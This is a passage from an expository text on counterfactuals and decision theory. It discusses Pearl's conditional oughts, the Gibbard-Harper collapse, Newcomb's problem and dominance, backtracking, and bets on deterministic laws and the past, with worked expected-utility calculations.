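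He solves this by considering every intervention that would make the antecedent true and weighting each by its probability, given the facts we have kept. In the case with two riflemen, he supposes that the colonel has a 1% chance of withholding the order and that each rifleman has a 10% chance of failing to fire when ordered. If they had not both fired, the most likely explanation is that just one of them failed, so the probability that the prisoner would still have died is about 0.9. We know nothing about the two switches, so he gives equal weight to the three ways they might not both be up. The light is off in two of these, so the conditional has a probability of 2/3, which may explain why many people called it indeterminate.

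These are plausible results for English, but the weights reintroduce evidential reasoning. If we know the colonel is soft-hearted, the best explanation of why the riflemen did not both fire is that he never gave the order, which makes it less likely that the prisoner would still have died. This is backtracking, even if Lassiter uses it only to choose among interventions. A deliberating agent can often avoid the problem by evaluating specific alternatives separately. For example, "If I did not sail" covers staying in bed, mending the nets and selling the boat.

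### Oughts that reverse when the evidence changes

An added condition can reverse practical advice, much as it can reverse a counterfactual in a Sobel sequence. Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, describes two robots, one of which complains that it is too dark. The other replies that the first robot ought to push the light switch up. On hearing that the switch is already up, it says that the first robot ought to push the switch down.

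Pearl interprets "you ought to do A if C" as the claim that, once you have observed C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. He uses rough orders of magnitude instead of exact probabilities. He assigns each world a whole number that measures how surprising it would be. A world ranked 0 is a serious possibility, and each step up the scale is vastly less probable. He ranks utilities on a similar scale.

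The robots begin by assuming that the switch is normal, so that the light is on when it is up. An abnormal switch, which works the other way round, has a surprise of 1. The advice then follows in these steps:

1. The room is dark. The least surprising explanation is that the switch is normal and down.
2. If the robot pushed a normal switch up, the light would go on. So it ought to push the switch up.
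3. The robot learns that the switch is up. Since the room is dark, the switch must be abnormal.
4. If the robot pushed an abnormal switch down, the light would go on. So it ought to push the switch down.

Pearl also assumes that things stay as they are unless something causes them to change. Without this assumption, the robot might expect the switch to turn back into a normal one as soon as the robot touched it.

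The robot learns the condition C rather than supposing it as part of its action. The reversal is therefore no more puzzling than the sailor's decision to stay ashore after seeing the barometer. Moving C into the antecedent would be a serious mistake. The robot knows that the room is dark, and it would push the switch to change that. If it evaluated "I push the switch and the room is still dark", it would find no reason to push the switch.

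Pearl gives another example of why the source of a fact matters. During a drought, finding the ground wet is good news because it suggests that it has rained, but wetting the ground with a hose doesn't suggest rain. He identifies this with the difference between conditioning and imaging, and argues that earlier logics of "ought" ran into paradoxes because they couldn't represent it. Very few general laws hold in his own theory, but one that does is a version of the sure-thing principle: if you ought to do A given C, and you ought to do A given ¬C, then you ought to do A without finding out whether C is true.

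His criterion also has the odd consequence, as he admits, that if it is cloudy and you have no umbrella, you ought to stop the rain. Nobody can stop the rain, but neither the beliefs nor the utilities in his theory represent what an agent can control. He suggests adding this information to the causal model by giving actions preconditions that can be met only at a loss of utility. The sailor's theory needs the same kind of information to exclude "sail in calm weather" from her list of options.

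### Learning one's own act

An agent can also learn which act she has performed. Gibbard and Harper proved that if she does, the difference between her counterfactual credences and her conditional ones disappears. The proof uses one principle, which follows from Modus Ponens and conditional excluded middle: if A is true, then A □→ C is true exactly when C is true. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, gives the derivation:

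P(A □→ C | A) = P((A □→ C) ∧ A) / P(A) = P(C ∧ A) / P(A) = P(C | A)

The first and last steps apply the definition of conditional probability, and the middle step applies the principle. Composition gives the same result in causal models, because if the agent in fact does A, an intervention that sets her act to A changes nothing.

Fusco uses the result to assess an influential objection to causal decision theory, which Andy Egan published in 2007. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She wants to shoot him if she would hit, but not if she would miss. A certain brain lesion makes people likely to shoot and also gives them bad aim. Mary is fairly confident that she does not have it and that she will not shoot. We can give her the following credences and assume that she would hit if and only if she does not have the lesion:

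| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Does not shoot | 0.04 | 0.76 |

Let a hit be worth 10, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. Mary's credence that she would hit if she shot is 0.04 + 0.76 = 0.8, so U(shoot) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, and causal decision theory recommends shooting. But given that she shoots, her credence that she has no lesion is only 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. Egan thinks that Mary should not shoot, and that she should anticipate what she will believe about her aim once she has shot. This "future-directed" version of causal decision theory weights the outcomes of each act by P(A □→ C | A). Shooting is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6, which is less than the 0 for not shooting.

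But Gibbard and Harper's result implies that these weights are just P(C | A), so the future-directed theory always recommends the same acts as evidential decision theory. This is awkward for Egan, who wanted a theory that agrees with causal decision theory about Newcomb's problem but not about Mary. Fusco thinks it is awkward for causal decision theorists too, because Mary seems to have a good reason to rely on her later credences if they will be better informed than her present ones.

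Fusco shows that the problem remains even if one gives up conditional excluded middle, as Lewis did, and uses counterfactuals about objective chances. It may not be settled whether a coin would land heads, but it can be settled what the chance of heads would be, and the same proof then applies to claims about chances. The proof requires only that when A is true, the closest world where A is true is the actual one.

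Fusco prefers to question whether people should always learn by conditioning. Suppose someone is certain that it is not raining and then learns that it might be. Her credence in rain should rise above zero, but conditioning can never raise a credence from zero. Fusco suggests that counterfactuals about chances may be similar. On her proposal, an agent who performs an act should set her credence in each outcome to the chance she had expected it to have if she performed the act.

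She presents this as a sketch. It implies that Mary, after pulling the trigger, would keep her credence of 0.8 that she will hit. But most people in her position who shoot have the lesion, and a bystander who knew this would expect her to miss. It is hard to see why Mary should ignore this evidence just because the act was her own.

The simpler reply, which Fusco also describes, is that Egan's argument is the familiar evidential argument in a new form, and that causal decision theorists already have reasons to reject it. The calculations support this reply, because the collapse applies only to the act that Mary learns she has performed. If she learns that she has not shot, her credence that she has no lesion rises to 0.76 / 0.8 = 0.95, and she should think that shooting would have been worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9. This figure has no role in the future-directed theory, where the value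 of shooting depends on the credences Mary would have after shooting, and the value of not shooting depends on those she would have after not shooting. The theory therefore compares values that come from different states of belief. If Mary valued both acts by the credences she would have after performing one of them, she would wish that she had performed the other.

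## Newcomb's problem and the choice of states

To calculate an expected utility, an agent usually divides the possibilities into states. For the sailor, the obvious division was into calm and stormy weather. Newcomb's problem has two natural divisions, and they seem to support opposite choices.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this. Like Dorst, we assume that the predictor is 99% accurate, so that given either choice, her credence that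 it predicted that choice is 0.99. We also assume that she cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

There are four possible outcomes, which the agent can group by what is in the opaque box or by whether the prediction is right:

| | Box full | Box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

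Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whether she adds "and the box is full" or "and the box is empty" to both acts. So it seems that she should take both boxes.

But she could add "and the prediction is right" or "and the prediction is wrong" instead, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. One-boxing then scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing scores 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Now it seems she should take only the opaque box.

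### Why the causal theorist prefers the first division

The predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty before the agent chose, and her act cannot change its contents. "The box is full" is therefore act-independent on the non-backtracking reading that causal decision theorists use. Whether the prediction is right depends on her act, given what was predicted. If the box is full, one-boxing would make the prediction right and two-boxing would make it wrong.

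This produces a short Sobel sequence. Suppose the box is full. Then "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" is true. But "if I took both boxes and the prediction was right, I would get $1,000" is also true, because the predictor would have had to leave the box empty.

A causal decision theorist can still use the second division if she lets the states' weights differ between the acts. Let q be the agent's credence that the box is full. If the agent took one box, the prediction would be right if and only if the box is full, so the weight for "right" is q. If the agent took both, the prediction would be right if and only if the box is empty, so the weight for "right" is 1 − q. These two weights add up to 1, so they cannot both be 0.99.

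If she thinks she is equally likely to choose either act, then q = 0.5. One-boxing is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000. The division into "full" and "empty" gives the same figures.

An evidential decision theorist also gets the same answer from both divisions, but her answer is to take one box. Her credence that the box is full is 0.99 given that she takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both. With these weights, the first division also yields $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The disagreement is therefore about the weights, and the choice of states matters only if the agent insists on using the same weights for every act.

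### Dependency hypotheses

In 1981, Lewis proposed a version of causal decision theory that does use the same weights for every act, so he had to say which states are suitable. He called them dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The expected utility of an act is then:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A ∧ K)

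Here Lewis extends V from single worlds to propositions. V(A ∧ K) is the average value of the worlds where A and K are both true, weighted by the agent's credences conditional on A ∧ K. V(A) is the evidential value we earlier wrote as E(A).

Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. According to one, the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. According to the other, she would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. As Gallow explains, if each act has a definite outcome, we can write a dependency hypothesis as a list of counterfactuals, one for each act. Lewis's formula then gives the same results as Stalnaker's.

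The evidential formula differs in just one place:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(A ∧ K)

Both formulas evaluate the act under each dependency hypothesis. The evidential theorist then weights each result by the hypothesis's probability given the act, while Lewis weights it by the hypothesis's unconditional probability. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, notes that the agent's choice does not affect which dependency hypothesis is true. Once we assume a particular hypothesis, the act provides no further evidence about the box, so its value as a sign does not affect the result under that hypothesis.

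In Lewis's formula, V(A ∧ K) is undefined if the agent gives A ∧ K no credence. Suppose she is certain that the predictor never errs. She then gives no credence to taking one box and finding it empty, so the formula leaves the expected utility of one-boxing undefined (unless she is also certain that the box is full). Lewis avoided the problem by assuming that agents are never absolutely certain of such things. Sobel's version does not need this assumption, because his imaging function describes what would happen if the agent acted, whatever credence she gives that outcome.

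Some people think one-boxing is obviously right with a perfect predictor, since the choice is then just between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sobel disagreed. An agent who takes one box is certain to get $1,000,000, but she would still have done better by taking both.

Rabinowicz describes another case where the two versions disagree, in which an agent believes she has foreknowledge of a chance event. Suppose she can play a free game in which she wins $10 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails. She is certain that the chance of heads would be 0.5, but a hunch makes her 70% confident that the coin will land heads if she plays. On Lewis's formula, playing is worth 0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $10 = $4. Sobel's formula weights the outcomes by their chances, so playing is worth $0. Apart from such unusual agents, the formulas agree if we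 identify dependency hypotheses with claims about what the chances would be.

### When simpler states are enough

Full dependency hypotheses, which specify how everything an agent cares about depends on her choice, are too long to use. In Newcomb's problem, she would rather use the states "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty" if they suffice. In 1989 Sobel proved two partition theorems about using such simpler states in his version of causal decision theory, where a partition is a set of states of which exactly one is true. The theorems correspond to the distinction between learning a fact and supposing it.

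The theorem about learning applies to every partition. If the states are F₁, F₂ and so on, then:

U(A) = Σ P(Fᵢ) · U_Fᵢ(A)

Here U_Fᵢ(A) is the expected utility A would have if the agent learned Fᵢ. With a selection function, the proof regroups the terms of U(A) = Σ P(w) · V(f(A, w)). We average over the worlds where each Fᵢ is true, then add up these averages, weighting each by the probability of Fᵢ.

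This works even for the states "right" and "wrong". If q = 0.5 and the agent learns only that the prediction is right, she still doesn't know what it was, and her credence that the box is full stays at 0.5. The causal calculation still favours two-boxing, by $501,000 to $500,000. But supposing that the prediction is right lowers the value of two-boxing to $1,000.

The theorem about supposing is more useful in practice, because U(A ∧ Fᵢ) is often easy to read off a table. But it holds only for partitions of a certain kind:

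U(A) = Σ P(Fᵢ) · U(A ∧ Fᵢ)

If we use Stalnaker's selection function, two conditions are enough to guarantee this equation:

1. Each state is act-independent.
2. Each state, together with the act, settles everything the agent cares about.

To see why, take any world w, and let Fᵢ be the state that is true there. By the first condition, Fᵢ would still be true if the agent did A, so f(A, w) is a world where A and Fᵢ are both true. By the second condition, all such worlds have the same value, which is U(A ∧ Fᵢ). The worlds where Fᵢ is true therefore contribute P(Fᵢ) · U(A ∧ Fᵢ) to the total.

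"Full" and "empty" meet both conditions, while "right" and "wrong" meet only the second. For a case that meets only the first, suppose that a locked box contains $10. The lock is equally likely to be red or blue, and a hidden key always matches its colour, so trying the key is worth $10. Now suppose that the agent tries the key and it is red. If the lock is in fact blue, and we hold that fixed, the red key would not fit. Trying the key is therefore worth only $5 on the supposition that it is red, and likewise on the supposition that it is blue. The average is $5 instead of the correct $10, even though the key's colour does not depend on whether anyone tries it. If the agent instead learned that the key was red, she would infer that the lock was red too, and trying the key would still be worth $10.

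Lewis's formula gives the right answer about the key because V(A ∧ Fᵢ) uses conditional credences. For the same reason, it can give the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem if the states are too coarse. Suppose the agent uses only the states "it is raining" and "it is not raining", which are unrelated to the boxes. Whatever the weather, taking one box is evidence that the opaque box is full. The formula therefore gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as evidential decision theory does. If the only state is one that is true in every world, Lewis's formula becomes the evidential formula.

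To exclude such cases, Lewis required a "rich" partition. Gallow explains that a partition is rich if adding a dependency hypothesis to an act and a state never changes their value, so that V(A ∧ S ∧ K) = V(A ∧ S). The partition into "full" and "empty" is rich, because an agent who knows what is in the opaque box and which boxes she takes knows how much money she gets. Adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of the opaque box, to a suitable set of states makes no difference. Gallow proves a general result of this kind for states that fix the chances of outcomes, provided the agent has no advance information about chance events.

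These theorems help only an agent who already knows which facts depend on her acts. She cannot learn this from the probabilities alone, since they show only that her choice and the contents of the box are correlated. According to Hitchcock's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, probabilistic theories of causation deal with misleading correlations in the same way, by conditioning on the members of a carefully chosen partition.

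### Dominance

Most arguments for two-boxing don't involve expected utilities at all. The opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, and if it is empty, taking both is also better by $1,000. So taking both is better. This is dominance reasoning, and we can break it down into three steps:

1. Strengthen both acts by adding a state.
2. Compare the strengthened acts, and do the same for every other state.
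3. Reassemble the cases by concluding that the act that is better in each state is better with no state added.

Only the last step is risky. For a single act, a similar step is always valid on the closest-worlds accounts. If C would be true given A ∧ F and also given A ∧ ¬F, then C would be true given A. This is an instance of the Disjunction principle, since A is equivalent to "A ∧ F or A ∧ ¬F". So the agent can infer that if she took both boxes, she would get at least $1,000.

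To call one act *better* than another is to compare two antecedents, and the state that would hold given one act might not hold given the other. The student who decided not to study for his exam overlooked that he might pass if he studied and fail if he did not.

Reassembly is valid if the partition satisfies the equation about supposing for both acts. Suppose B is better than A in every state. Then:

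U(B) − U(A) = Σ P(Fᵢ) · [U(B ∧ Fᵢ) − U(A ∧ Fᵢ)]

Every difference in brackets is positive, so B has the higher expected utility, provided the weights are the same for both acts. Fusco's corresponding condition for imaging is that if an agent is certain that a state is causally independent of her acts, supposing an act must not change the state's probability. In Newcomb's problem, the difference in expected utility is q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000, whatever q is.

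If the states are instead defined by whether the prediction is right or wrong, neither choice dominates, even if the states are independent of the choice. One-boxing is better by $999,000 if the prediction is right, and two-boxing is better by $1,001,000 if it is wrong.

Whether a fact is act-independent also depends on the decision. Suppose someone expects to face Newcomb's problem next year and can train herself to be a one-boxer before the predictor examines her. Her training would affect the prediction, so she cannot use "the box will be full" and "the box will be empty" to argue that training is pointless. If the training is easy and reliable, she should do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal decision theorist can accept this and still hold that taking only one box is irrational once the boxes are in place.

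Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing without relying on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, they argue that the dominance principle has counterexamples even when the states are causally independent of the acts. They rely instead on a principle that connects rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value. If they are right about the counterexamples, maximizing U must also be wrong in those cases, because dominance over suitable states guarantees a higher U, as we just saw.

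### Horgan's case for backtracking

So far we have assumed that the contents of the box would be the same whatever the agent did. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended one-boxing by rejecting this assumption. He observed that similarity between worlds is vague, so we can read the agent's counterfactuals in two ways. Suppose the box is full and she is about to take only that box. What would happen if she took both boxes?

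On the standard reading, we keep the box full and suppose that the predictor made a mistake. On the backtracking reading, we keep the prediction right, so the predictor foresaw two-boxing and left the box empty. Ordinary English allows both readings. It's natural to say, "If I took both boxes, the predictor would have known I was going to."

Horgan argued that the backtracking reading is the better guide to action here. The agent is almost certain that the prediction will be right whatever she does. Yet on the standard reading, she must evaluate at least one of her acts by imagining that the prediction is wrong. If the box is full, for example, she evaluates two-boxing by a world where she leaves with $1,001,000, although she is almost certain she will not get that much by taking both boxes. On the backtracking reading, she evaluates each act by the kind of world she expects to be in if she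 performs it.

On this reading, the prediction would be right (or wrong) whichever act she performed, so "right" and "wrong" are now act-independent, and "full" and "empty" are not. The weights of 0.99 and 0.01 are therefore legitimate, and one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing. The dominance argument fails because the contents of the box would vary with her choice. The two conditions for reassembly cannot settle which reading to use, because the first is itself stated with a counterfactual.

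### The causal theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist can agree that backtracking readings of counterfactuals are acceptable English but deny that they should guide action. The money is already in the opaque box or it is not. A friend who could see inside would want the agent to take both boxes whatever he saw. A backtracking reading makes the contents vary with her choice as if she could control them, and both sides agree that she cannot.

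Horgan can answer that the friend has evidence the agent lacks, and that "she would get $1,000 more by taking both" already assumes the standard reading. This is a fair response to the claim that one-boxing is simply a blunder. But the causal theorist chooses that reading because she thinks deliberation is about what an act would bring about. That reason will not persuade someone who thinks an agent should also consider what her act is evidence of, so the dispute becomes the familiar one between causal and evidential decision theory.

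The woman on the roof also backtracked when she argued that there would be a net if she jumped, but her case does not settle whether backtracking is acceptable in Newcomb's problem. There is no evidence that there will be a net if she jumps, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem has excellent evidence that the opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if she takes only that box. Horgan's argument supports backtracking only where such evidence exists.

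Medical versions of the problem are harder for Horgan. In these cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as realistic, a medical condition causes both an illness and some harmless behaviour, such as eating a pleasant food. A backtracking reasoner could say, "If I didn't eat it, I wouldn't have the condition," and go without. Most people find this absurd, since going without the food does nothing for her health. Horgan's defender might reply that the condition leads to eating by producing a craving, and that once she notices the craving, eating provides no further evidence of the condition. But we can stipulate that it does. The backtracking argument then has the same form as in Newcomb's problem but is much less attractive.

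On the standard reading, either "if I took one box, the predictor would have predicted it" or "if I took both boxes, the predictor would have predicted it" must be false, even if the predictor never makes a mistake. *Two-boxing is irrational* points this out and doubts that English works this way. The causal theorist can reply that a predictor who is always right in fact might have been wrong if the agent had chosen differently. She can also give up the claim about English and simply specify the reading she needs.

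John Martin Fischer went further and claimed that a two-boxer could accept the relevant backtracking counterfactuals and still use the dominance argument. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that this fails. The condition on reassembly helps explain why. If the agent weights the outcomes by the backtracking counterfactuals, the probability that the box is full differs between her acts, and she cannot reassemble the cases. She can accept those counterfactuals as true and keep the dominance argument only if she bases her choice on a different kind of conditional.

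One-boxers also point out that they end up richer. If many people play, those who take one box get $990,000 on average and those who take both get $11,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Two-boxers mostly find the opaque box empty, but each gets $1,000 more than she would have got by taking only that box. *Richness and rationality* lists Lewis and Horgan among those who think that the argument from wealth doesn't settle the debate. Functional decision theorists also recommend one-boxing, but for different reasons.

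Horgan later traced Newcomb's problem to our ordinary concept of practical rationality, which, according to the publisher's description of his *Essays on Paradoxes*, includes standards that can conflict. If that is right, a better choice of states will not resolve the conflict, because each standard has its own criterion for which states are independent of the act.

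## Known facts that would be false if one acted otherwise

An agent can be certain of a fact that would have been false if she had acted differently, so her certainty does not make it safe to add the fact to a counterfactual's antecedent. In a deterministic world, for example, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different if she had acted differently, even though they seem the least likely things to vary with her choice.

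### The past, the laws and the act

Let H be a complete description of the world at some time in the distant past, and let L be the laws of nature. If L is deterministic, H and L together entail everything that happens afterwards, including what the agent does now. Suppose they entail that she does A. Then in every possible world where she does some other act B instead, H or L is false, although H and L are both actually true.

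Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, presents this as a puzzle about someone who does not blink at a certain moment. Three claims seem right:

- If he had blinked, the distant past would have been the same.
- If he had blinked, the laws of nature would still have been true.
- Whatever follows from things that would have been true if he had blinked would also have been true.

Given determinism, these claims imply that every actual truth would still have been true, including that he did not blink. One could accept this and conclude that counterfactuals are useless in a deterministic world. Dorr replies that people are good at working out which dominoes would ring a bell if they fell, and reason in much the same way whether or not the dominoes obey deterministic laws. If he is right, one of the three claims is false.

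Lewis rejected the claim about the laws. By his standard, the closest world where the agent does B matches ours until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" leads her to do B. The miracle violates our world's laws but not the slightly different laws of that world. Dorr instead rejects the claim about the past. On his view, the closest world obeys our laws throughout, and its past differs from ours all the way back, but only in microscopic details.

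In most decisions, it does not matter whether the laws or the past would have been different if one had acted otherwise. The sailor has the same boat and the same weather whether a law fails for an instant in her brain or a few particles started out elsewhere. The difference matters only if the value of an outcome depends on the laws or the past. In Dorr's example, a philosopher called Frank has spent his career defending L, which is true. Lewis's account implies that if someone had brought Frank some water during a debate, L would have been false and Frank would have spent his career defending an error. Dorr thinks this is clearly false, and McNamara agrees in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*.

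### A bet on the laws

Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, uses bets on the laws and the past to argue against causal decision theory. Gallow adapts one of these bets as follows. An agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. She must choose between two bets:

| | No law is ever violated | A law is violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | $10 | $0 |
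| **Bet B** | $1 | $11 |

She should surely take bet A, because she is certain that she will win $10 if she takes it and only $1 if she takes bet B. But suppose she uses causal decision theory with Lewis's account of counterfactuals. She does not know what the laws determine that she will do, so let p be her credence that she will take bet A. There are two cases:

- She takes bet A and wins $10. If she had taken bet B, a law would have been violated, so she would have won $11.
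- She takes bet B and wins $1. If she had taken bet A, a law would have been violated, so she would have won nothing.

The expected utilities are therefore:

U(A) = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p

U(B) = p × 11 + (1 − p) × 1 = 10p + 1

Bet B scores $1 more, whatever the value of p. If she adds "and no law is violated" to both acts, bet A scores 10 and bet B scores 1, so adding a fact she is certain of reverses the advice.

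In Ahmed's version, as McNamara presents it, one bet pays $1 if a particular system of laws is true, and the other pays $1 if it is false. If the agent is certain that the system is true, the two bets have the same expected utility, so she is permitted to bet against it. If she gives any credence to the possibility that it is false regardless of what she does, she must bet against it. By the same reasoning, someone who has excellent evidence for a deterministic theory and wants only to say what is true could have to deny the theory.

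### The same bet on the past

Dorr's account avoids this result, because on his view the laws would have held whichever bet she took. But suppose the bets depend instead on whether the universe began in some state c, and the agent is certain that it did. Bet A pays $10 if the initial state was c and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if it was c and $11 otherwise. According to Dorr, the initial state would have been slightly different if she had chosen differently, so by the same calculation as before, bet B scores $1 more than bet A. On Lewis's account the initial state would have been the same, so bet A scores $10 and bet B scores $1.

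| What would have been different | Better bet on the laws | Better bet on the initial state |
|---|---|---|
| The laws (Lewis) | B, by $1 | A, by $9 |
| The past (Dorr) | A, by $9 | B, by $1 |

The two problems are not equally serious, because physicists have sometimes been very confident of a deterministic theory, but nobody has a microscopic description of the early universe. Gallow reports Dorr's reply that a decision involving such a description is too outlandish for us to trust our judgments about it. The problem with c also arises only if the agent is certain of a description of it that could have been false. If c were described just as "the initial state, whatever it actually was", bet A could not lose, and it would be the better choice on any account.

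### Why certainty is not enough

Cautious monotonicity allows an agent to add F to A if F *would* be true if she did A. It is not enough that F is true, or that she is certain of it, as we saw with Goodman's match, which did not light. To add F safely when comparing A and B, she needs to be certain that F would hold whichever of the two she did.

In the bet on the laws, her credence in L is 1. But on Lewis's account, B □→ L is true only if she actually takes bet B, so her credence in B □→ L is 1 − p. If she is almost sure that she will take bet A, this credence is close to zero, and adding L lowers the value of bet B by 10p, or almost $10. Learning L would change nothing, since she already believes it. We found earlier that supposing and learning agree about any act-independent fact of which the agent is certain, but on Lewis's account L is not act-independent.

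The case also shows the limits of two simple rules for choosing an antecedent. The first is to suppose only the act and let the conditional settle everything else. This leads to bad choices when the agent is betting on the laws and the conditional lets them vary. The second is to suppose the act together with everything one knows. An agent who knew both H and L could not follow this rule, because the antecedent would be impossible for every act but one.

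### Ahmed's bet on the past

Ahmed also has a bet on the past in which the agent does not know whether H is true. In McNamara's version, H is a proposition about the distant past, and the agent is almost certain of L. If H and L are both true, they determine that she takes bet 1. If H is false and L is true, they determine that she takes bet 2. The payoffs are:

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
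| **Bet 1** | $1 | −$10 |
| **Bet 2** | $10 | −$1 |

On Lewis's account, H would have the same truth value whichever bet she took. Bet 2 is $9 better whether H is true or false, so she should take it. But she is almost certain she will win $1 if she takes bet 1 and lose $1 if she takes bet 2. Ahmed (2010) objects in *Causal Decision Theory Is False* that the theory recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

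This case is much like Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the contents of the opaque box. As McNamara notes, Adam Elga thinks that anyone who accepts the dominance argument for two-boxing is under pressure to accept it here as well. Schwarz goes further in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. He does not regard this case as a serious challenge to causal decision theory, and thinks the serious challenge is the bet on the laws. This seems right, because people who two-box already accept that their act can be bad news about a past they cannot change. They have no similar reason to bet against a theory they firmly believe.

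### Counting only what the act would cause

Lewis held that if the agent had acted differently, a law would have been violated, but her act would not have caused the violation. This suggests that the agent should ignore whatever her act would not cause, as with Sobel's causal conditional.

Schwarz tests this proposal on Frank, who would like to give $1,000 to charity but is fairly sure that he won't. On Lewis's account, if Frank gave the money, his life's work would have been a mistake, which seems to be a strong reason not to give it. The causal restriction removes this reason, since the donation would not cause L to be false. The restriction also works on Dorr's account if Frank has instead spent his life defending a detailed hypothesis about the past.

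But now suppose that Frank must affirm or deny L, that Tim will believe whatever he says, and that Frank wants Tim to have a true belief. On Lewis's account, if Frank denied L, L would be false, so his denial would cause Tim to have a true belief. Denying L therefore looks at least as good as affirming it, even with the causal restriction. The restriction also fails to solve the problem of the bet on the laws, because the winnings in that bet are likewise an effect of the agent's choice.

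### Giving up an inference

Gallow thinks that neither the laws nor the initial state would have been different, so he rejects the last of Dorr's three claims. He evaluates a counterfactual with a causal model that correctly represents what influences what. One model has variables for the agent's choice, whether a law is violated, and her winnings. Her choice doesn't influence whether a law is violated, so if we set her choice to bet B, the laws still hold and she wins $1. A second model replaces the variable for violations with one for the initial state, and she again wins $1 by taking bet B. With these counterfactuals, causal decision theory recommends bet A in both cases.

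No single model can contain her choice, the initial state and whether a law is violated. In a correct model, it must be possible for the variables to have any combination of values, but she cannot take bet B if the initial state and the laws together entail that she takes bet A. Gallow therefore gives up the following inference:

From A □→ F, A □→ G, and the fact that F and G together entail S, infer A □→ S.

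The agent can say that if she took bet B, the laws would still hold. She can also say that if she took bet B, the initial state would still be c. But she cannot combine these claims to infer that if she took bet B, she would take bet A.

This is a serious drawback, because the inference is valid on any account based on the closest worlds where A is true. If F and G are both true in those worlds, so is everything they together entail. Gallow's proposal also limits which outcomes we can use in the formula for U(A). No possible world contains bet B together with the actual laws and initial state, so no whole world can be the one that would result from taking the bet. The formula has to use less specific outcomes, such as "she wins $1".

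Gallow admits that his semantics gives no verdict if we combine the two bets. Suppose bet A pays $10 if the initial state was c *and* no law is ever violated, and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if both conditions hold and $11 otherwise. He thinks it is unclear which bet is rational, because it is unclear whether the agent controls the combined proposition. An agent can control a combination without controlling its parts. For example, I cannot make a coin land heads or make it land tails, but I can ensure that it does neither by not flipping it.

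The example is sound, but it does not make the combined bet seem any less clear. The agent is still certain that bet A will pay $10 if she takes it and that bet B will pay $1. If bet A was the obvious choice in the separate cases because of this certainty, it should be the obvious choice here too.

### Setting some outcomes aside

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep the usual counterfactuals but hold that some of them are irrelevant to choice. They imagine Simone, who is 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. If she accepts a bet, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. She also knows that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet. Under causal decision theory, the value of accepting is 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9,899.90, although she can win only if a law is violated.

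Their *selective causal decision theory* has three steps:

1. For each act, set aside the states in which performing it would violate a law.
2. Rescale the agent's credences in the remaining states so that they add up to one.
3. Use these credences to calculate the act's expected utility.

When Simone evaluates accepting the bet, only the state in which H is false remains, so accepting is worth −10. Refusing is worth 0, so she should refuse. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is merely reliable, no outcome requires a violation of the laws, and the theory still recommends two-boxing.

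A rival reply, due to Sobel and Joyce, is that these cases are not real decisions. Sobel argued that the agent cannot consistently think that both acts are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson object that, by this reasoning, nobody who believes in determinism ever faces a decision. Joyce's version is more careful. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which do not determine what she does. She stops deliberating and starts predicting her own behaviour only if each state settles her act. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case where each state rules out just one of three acts:

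| | State 1 (rules out act 1) | State 2 (rules out act 2) | State 3 (rules out act 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act 1** | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Act 2** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Act 3** | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every state leaves two acts available, so there is a decision to make. If the agent is confident of state 1, causal decision theory recommends act 1 for a prize that the laws prevent her from winning. The selective theory values act 1 at 0 and the others at 10 each, so it recommends against act 1, which is clearly better advice.

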